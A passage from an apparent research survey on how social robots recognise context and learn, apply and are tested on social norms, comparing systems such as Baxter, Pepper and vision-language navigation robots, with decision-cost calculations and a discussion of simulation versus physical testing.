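| Chen and colleagues | Rules and weights in the prompt, plus the user's instruction | Edit the rules or give a new instruction |
| Fang and colleagues | Mostly in the trained model | Train it on new examples |
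| Peng and colleagues | In a general-purpose VLM, under broad instructions | Add a rule to the prompt |
| Liao and colleagues | In a general-purpose VLM; the cost map shows only the resulting scores | Add a rule to the prompt |
| Bu and colleagues | In a general-purpose VLM, under prompts about the task | Add a rule to the prompt |

Only the first two contain explicit norms, and the second has run only in simulation. The other four can produce acceptable motion, but nobody can look up which norm produced it.

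A norm is easiest to inspect when it is written as a sentence in a prompt. Song and colleagues suggest replacing "right" with "left" for countries where people walk on the left, which would take seconds. They did not test this change on the robot. A test would be useful because stating the rule hardly helped in the simulated road crossings. The same weight, γ, applies to all social advice, so a designer can't make the robot treat queue-jumping as more serious than passing on the wrong side without adding something to the controller.

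Several of the models also explain their choices in words, but these explanations are not stored norms and may be inaccurate. In Bu's study, the actions were right more often than the descriptions they were supposed to be based on, so some correct actions followed wrong descriptions of what the person had done.

None of the six systems changes its norms when someone objects. Liao's system comes closest to picking up local customs, because its VLM can give a score of −1 to a person walking in the same direction as the robot, which makes the space around that person attractive. Where people keep left, the robot would tend to keep left behind them. It would also follow someone who cuts through a queue, unless the VLM detected this and changed the score in time.

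## How the cases link sensors to norms, and what their tests can show

The robots that use vision-language models can use a camera image to move considerately, but they don't change their norms when someone objects. Baxter changes its norms after a reprimand, but it needs a printed tag on every object. Most of the other systems also solve one part of the problem and leave the rest to a person or a simulator. The table compares nine of these systems.

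| Case | Form of the norm | Source of the context | Learning signal | Effect on action | Level of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues (photographs) | Rule with an uncertainty interval | Label from the researchers | Yes-or-no answers | None | Recorded data, simulation |
| Ayub and Wagner (Pepper) | Permission with an interval for each type of room | Robot's camera, then a person's label | Yes-or-no answers | None | Staged physical |
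| Tan and colleagues (Baxter) | Rule that forbids an action under certain conditions | Tagged objects, people's claims | Reprimands, permissions, stated rules | Robot refuses forbidden actions | Simulation, staged physical |
| Tomic and colleagues (institutions) | Abstract rule about roles, actions and artifacts | Designer's choice | None for the norms | Constrains the planner or supplies the reward | Simulation, staged physical |
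| Kasenberg and Scheutz (temporal logic) | Formula with a weight | Exact labels from the simulator | Demonstrations by a program, for the weights only | Planner minimises the cost of violations | Simulation |
| Malle and colleagues (teaching) | Context, action and graded force | Teacher's description | Instruction and evaluation | Penalises plans (proposed) | Simulation, for parts of the method |
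| *Mind the Context* (scores) | Nine scores, no explicit norm | Synthetic images | Average human ratings | None | Recorded data |
| Zhao and colleagues (*NormAct*) | Unstated norm that the model has to supply | Rendered first-person images | None for the planner | Model plans around the norm, if it thinks of it | Simulation |
| Song and colleagues (VLM-Social-Nav) | Sentence in the prompt | Robot's camera | None | Adds a cost to some movements | Staged physical |

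Only Baxter learned a norm from people and acted on it with a physical body. Song's robot acted on norms written by the researchers, and Pepper learned norms without acting on them. Four of the nine systems took the context from images, which were computer-generated in two cases. None of the nine reached the level of everyday use.

### From a camera image to a corrected action

To follow norms in a room that nobody has prepared, a robot needs a chain of six abilities:

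1. Recognise the context and state how confident it is.
2. Ground the people, objects and actions that its norms mention.
3. Activate the norms that apply.
4. Resolve conflicts between them.
5. Choose an action and carry it out in time.
6. Take correction.

Pepper came closest to recognising its context. Its classifier uses a softmax, a formula that gives each category a score between 0 and 1, with all the scores adding up to 1. Pepper computes something like "0.7 library, 0.3 classroom", but the program keeps only the top category. Even if it kept the scores, a designer would have to check them against real rooms, because a network that gives a score of 0.7 may be right much more or less than 70% of the time. Sarathy and colleagues' data format allows for uncertain recognition by letting the weight of an observation include how reliably the observer detects context.

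Several systems can ground some of the terms in a norm. Baxter links objects to their probable owners. The navigation robots locate people with cameras and lidar, which is enough for a norm about distance but not for one about nurses or guests. Liao and colleagues write the model's judgments into a cost map, which ties each judgment to an area of the floor. Pepper's actions are commands it can already carry out.

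Systems with explicit norms activate them mostly by looking up the norms stored under a label, which is easy once the label is correct. Activation was the main difficulty for the vision-language models in *NormAct*, which often did not follow a norm until a prompt mentioned it.

The planners that use temporal logic have the most developed methods for resolving conflicts between norms. Baxter has no such method, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding existing ones, including Kasenberg and Scheutz's. But Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner assumes exact labels and slows down sharply as the number of norms grows, so it would need changes before it could run on a robot with uncertain estimates of who owns what.

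Song's and Liao's robots can act on norms in time because a fast controller keeps driving while the language model is still computing. Correction is possible with Baxter and in the Brown teaching studies. No system in the table has both timely execution and correction. Combining them would be difficult because a correction has to reach the component that caused the mistake, and a plain "no" doesn't identify that component.

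The parts also don't fit together as they are. A planner needs a measure of how bad a violation would be, which Pepper's intervals don't provide. A motion controller needs a score for each speed and direction. Cai and colleagues' roadmap for navigation puts "intermediate representations" between the model's reasoning and the control of the wheels. For norms in general, someone would have to add the missing information about severity.

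Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the first five links worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, all five would work together 59% of the time. A high score for one link is therefore weak evidence of how often the robot would behave well.

### Talk, stay silent or ask

A robot that states its confidence also needs a rule for using it. Suppose a robot near a doorway gives a probability of 0.7 to being in a library and 0.3 to being in a boardroom. In the data that Sarathy and colleagues used, 42% of participants accepted talking in the library and all of them accepted it in the boardroom. If these shares stand for the probability that talking is acceptable, the overall probability is:

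P(acceptable) = 0.7 · 0.42 + 0.3 · 1.0 = 0.594

A robot that talks whenever this number exceeds 0.5 would talk in this case, even though it assigns a higher probability to being in the library, where most people would not accept talking. It would keep talking until that probability reached about 86%.

The threshold of 0.5 is right only if both possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that talking where it is unacceptable has a cost of 3 and staying silent where talking is fine has a cost of 1. The options then compare as follows:

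| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Talk | 3 · (1 − 0.594) = 1.218 |
| Stay silent | 1 · 0.594 = 0.594 |
| Ask whether talking is allowed | Cost of asking, if the answer settles the matter |
| Ask which room this is | Cost of asking + 0.294 |

Silence is now better than talking, and asking about the norm is better still if it costs less than 0.594. In general, the robot should talk rather than stay silent only if:

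P(acceptable) > cost of talking wrongly / (cost of talking wrongly + cost of needless silence)

If the two errors are weighted 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.75. The same calculation could give Baxter's threshold for obeying a rule, which Tan and colleagues leave to the user. If throwing away someone's wallet is 19 times as bad as leaving an unwanted one on the table, the robot should refuse to throw a wallet away whenever the chance that the wallet has an owner is above 5%.

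Asking for the name of the room is less useful than asking for the norm, because the name leaves the norm uncertain. If the answer is "boardroom", the robot can talk with no expected loss. If it is "library", the robot should stay silent, with an expected loss of 0.42. The expected loss over both answers is 0.7 · 0.42 = 0.294, so knowing the room reduces the expected loss by about 0.3, roughly half the reduction from knowing the norm. Pepper always got the name of the room first, which made sense because it was storing norms by room. A robot that only needs to find out whether it may speak now should ask that directly.

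A simpler robot that follows the norms of the most likely room can make the wrong choice. It would be right to stay silent, but wrong to walk around, which 91% of participants accepted in the library and 32% in the boardroom. Including the chance of a boardroom lowers the probability that walking is acceptable to 0.733, just below the threshold, which is the same as for talking, so the robot should stand still.

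The calculation can also use intervals. Agent 1 in the 2017 simulation finished with [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library and [0.62, 1.0] for talking in the boardroom. Weighting the lower and upper bounds by 0.7 and 0.3 gives [0.375, 0.748]. This interval includes 0.5, so with equal costs the robot could not tell from this evidence whether to talk. The upper bound is just below 0.75, so with costs of 3 and 1 the robot should stay silent wherever in the interval the true value lies.

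However, 0.42 is a share of people, and treating it as a probability works best when only one person is listening. If three people with independent opinions sat in the library, the chance that at least one would object would be 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%. For the same reason, one person's "yes" may not be enough. The robot would have to ask someone with authority there, such as a librarian, or count each likely objection as a separate penalty.

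### What simulation controls and what it leaves out

Simulation lets researchers change one feature of a scene while keeping the rest the same. Tjomsland and colleagues built their living room in software because social arrangements in a real room are difficult to both control and vary. Simulation also makes tests repeatable. *SocNavBench* (2021), a test environment for robots that move among people, replays recorded pedestrian paths in 33 scenarios, so every navigation program is tested on the same pedestrian movements.

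When the simulator also supplies the true context, the robot can't mistake one context for another, so violations are easier to trace to faults in the norms or the planner. But this leaves out the recognition errors that a real robot would make. The simulator can also pause until a slow model produces its output, which hides the delay. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots trained by deep reinforcement learning, links their failures in the real world to noisy perception, people hidden from view, and human behaviour that the simulation didn't include.

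How people react to the robot is the hardest part to simulate. Recorded pedestrians cannot step aside, stop to stare or complain. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) therefore adds a "robot force" to a standard model of pedestrian movement. The researchers ran five scenarios with and without this force and measured how far the robot made simulated pedestrians deviate from their paths. This is a useful measure of how much the robot imposes on people, which counting collisions would miss. But the simulation only shows what follows from the assumed force, and researchers would have to observe real pedestrians to find out how strong it should be. Agrawal and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

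The choice of pedestrian model can change a robot's results considerably. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reconstructs street scenes from walking videos and places a simulated robot where the person with the camera was. The robot has to reach a point at least 15 metres ahead. One of the tested policies succeeded in about 76% of episodes with replayed pedestrians, about 89% with pedestrians controlled by a social-force model, and about 76% with pedestrians controlled by Trajectron++, a model that predicts people's movements. Pedestrians in a social-force model probably make way more readily, which made the same policy look safer.

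The researchers also ran the camera's recorded path through the simulator. It passed the collision criteria in only 72% of episodes, with 21% counted as collisions with pedestrians and 7% with fixed objects. The people filming are unlikely to have bumped into someone on a fifth of their walks, so the reconstruction must be inaccurate or the criteria too strict. Running human behaviour through a norm benchmark could reveal similar faults, such as a program that recognises a queue only if everyone stands in exactly the right place.

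Another useful check is to compare the robot with a very simple one. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey with its own simulation study, tests a robot that drives straight towards its goal and stops when someone is less than 0.2 metres away. If such a robot does about as well as a sophisticated one, the simulated people are probably doing most of the avoiding.

Researchers could add some of the missing errors to simulations by measuring how often a classifier confuses real rooms, giving the simulated robot the same wrong labels, and keeping the simulated people moving while the model computes. Tan's simulation included uncertain ownership and SONAR's included misjudged situations, but in both cases the researchers chose the amount of error. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than the clustered errors of a real classifier.

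### The same behaviour with virtual and physical robots

A result from simulation can fail to carry over to the real world because the robot behaves differently or because people do. The evidence about the robot's behavior is mostly descriptive. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) ran one navigation model on a wheeled robot in a real scene and in a simulated reconstruction of it, and reports "qualitatively consistent behaviors". *NavIsaacLab* (2026) moved a program trained only in simulation onto a small wheeled robot without further tuning. It describes two experiments, one on a route into a university building through a busy corridor and one in a crowded lobby. These demonstrations show that transfer is possible, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

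Experiments on people's reactions are more informative, and they find clear differences in preferred distance. Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, compared a physical Pepper with a virtual copy. Participants let the physical robot come closer. They also found the virtual one more discomforting, which Li and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. *Assessing perceived discomfort and proxemic behavior* used augmented reality, which adds a virtual robot to a person's view of the real room. A humanoid service robot approached each of 32 participants four times, once physically and three times as a virtual image of varying size. People again kept more distance from the virtual robot, but they reported no more discomfort with it. Discomfort therefore can't be the whole explanation, and people may also misjudge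 how far away a virtual object is.

Part of such a gap can come from the measurement. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024) recorded how close people let a small robot called Kuri come. The physical robot stopped one second after the participant's gesture, while the virtual one stopped almost at once. If the physical robot were moving at 0.3 metres per second, for example, it would travel another 30 centimetres after the gesture, making the recorded distance too short by that amount.

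A robot that learned its distance norms in virtual or augmented reality would probably keep too far away from people. The people who rated pictures for MANNERS-DB preferred the robot to be very close when it started a conversation, so a robot that learned from pictures may stand too close. A designer therefore can't correct both errors by reducing every distance learned on a screen.

Trust and understanding seem to carry over better. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, had people meet a museum service robot in the real world, in virtual reality or in a game-like version on a screen, and found no difference in trust or engagement. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, tested whether people understood a robot's guidance instructions when it was present virtually, remotely or physically, and found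 similar results in all but one set of conditions. This is plausible because people can see on a screen where a robot is pointing, even though a robot on a screen can't make them feel crowded.

People can still behave differently when their scores are similar. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people the same security job, half of them in two real university buildings and half in a digital copy on a screen. Over three 15-minute trials, each participant had to stop hackers and keep two servers cool with the help of two patrolling robots. The copy had the same floor plans and robot speeds, and each participant's virtual walking speed matched their real one.

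In the last trial, the average scores for protecting the servers from hackers were 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the virtual ones, and the difference was not significant. Ratings of trust and tests of situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what will happen next) didn't differ significantly either. But the virtual task was more mentally demanding, and the real one was more physically demanding. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". People in the virtual buildings patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants.

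For a norm learner, this difference in behaviour matters more than the similar scores. A robot that watched people in the digital copy would conclude that guards normally patrol, while one in the real buildings would conclude that they normally stay at the monitors. The virtual participants may have patrolled because it took no physical effort, or because their avatars felt slow and they wanted a head start. In either case, the software changed how often people patrolled, and a robot infers norms partly from how common a behaviour is.

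The lack of a significant difference in trust is also weak evidence that trust was the same. With 14 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues' *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* had a larger sample of 160 people and varied both whether the encounter was real or simulated and how interactive it was. Dallas and colleagues cite it among the studies that found differences in workload between settings. Separating the two factors would be valuable for research on norms, because most ratings of robot behaviour come from people who look at pictures rather than interact with the robot.

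### What a few staged runs leave open

A physical test includes real sensors and real delay, but a small one can miss even frequent violations. The table shows how high the true violation rate could be after a series of runs without any, using a one-sided 95% limit and assuming that runs are independent:

| Runs without a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
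| 21 | 13% |
| 488 | 0.6% |

Fang's team ran three trials per scene. Song's team completed 21 runs per method in each situation, but with only seven people, so the runs provide less information than 21 independent ones would. The most runs came from a field study in a crowded cafeteria, which *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* describes.

Repetition within one afternoon also can't show how people feel about a robot after a month. Someone may forgive it for interrupting once but object to the tenth interruption. People may also get used to a robot and allow it more. A test with first-time participants measures the norms people apply to an unfamiliar robot, and these may not last.

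The people in staged tests have also agreed to take part, and researchers have often selected them further. Dallas and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 64 who could walk at one metre per second and had no hearing impairment, and the average age was about 23. These criteria were reasonable for a task that involved hurrying between buildings and listening for alerts, but the results may not apply to care home residents. Pepper's test depended on an even more cooperative person, because Ayub and Wagner assumed that every room label and every answer about norms was correct.

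Staging an encounter can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *SocNavBench* argues for simulation because people who have to follow set paths may move unnaturally. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) argues that simulated humans are not realistic enough for benchmarking. Both objections are sound, and which one matters more depends on the norm. Pedestrians replayed from recordings are adequate for testing whether a robot detects a queue and goes to its end, but they are no use for testing whether it gives way politely, because politeness depends on how the other person responds.

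### Guidelines for testing social robots

The 2022 protocol proposes tests with a real robot and real people in a fixed set of common situations, which other researchers can repeat in their own buildings. Participants fill in questionnaires afterwards. In initial trials, their answers differed between navigation programs. This format is probably the most practical for a small laboratory, although the fixed situations leave it open to the objection about unnatural behaviour.

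*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) sets out eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (whether people can tell what the robot intends), politeness, social competency, understanding of others, proactivity and responsiveness to context. It also gives advice on metrics, scenarios, benchmarks, datasets and simulators. Context-specific norms fall mostly under responsiveness to context, but they affect the other principles too, because behaviour that is polite in a hospital corridor may be too timid in a railway station.

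Experts agree much less about what to measure. For *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024) interviewed specialists from industry and universities and found that avoiding collisions was the only measure all of the specialists considered important. They recommend ensuring safety first and then choosing measures that suit the intended use. For a library robot, these would have to include noise, which collision counts don't measure.

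These guidelines are about movement, so tests of other norms need some additions. The most useful addition would be matched settings, in which the furniture and people's positions stay the same but the norm changes, much as *LUDIUS* reverses some household rules in simulation. Researchers should also record the robot's context label, its active norms and its chosen action separately. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a robot misidentified the context or had the wrong norm, and they might miss both mistakes if together they happened to produce the correct action.

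Results should also include human performance. *Beyond Isolation* examined what happened when a pedestrian paused in the robot's way. The human operators whose runs served as the reference waited correctly in only 81.8% of these pauses. A robot that scored 80% would therefore be close to human level, though its score might look poor without that reference.

Few tests check whether a robot learns from correction, although every robot will need to. A researcher could let the robot break a norm, have a bystander object, and return the next day to see whether the robot behaves differently. The test should also include a room where the old behaviour is still right, because a robot that stops talking everywhere after one complaint in a library has learned the wrong norm.
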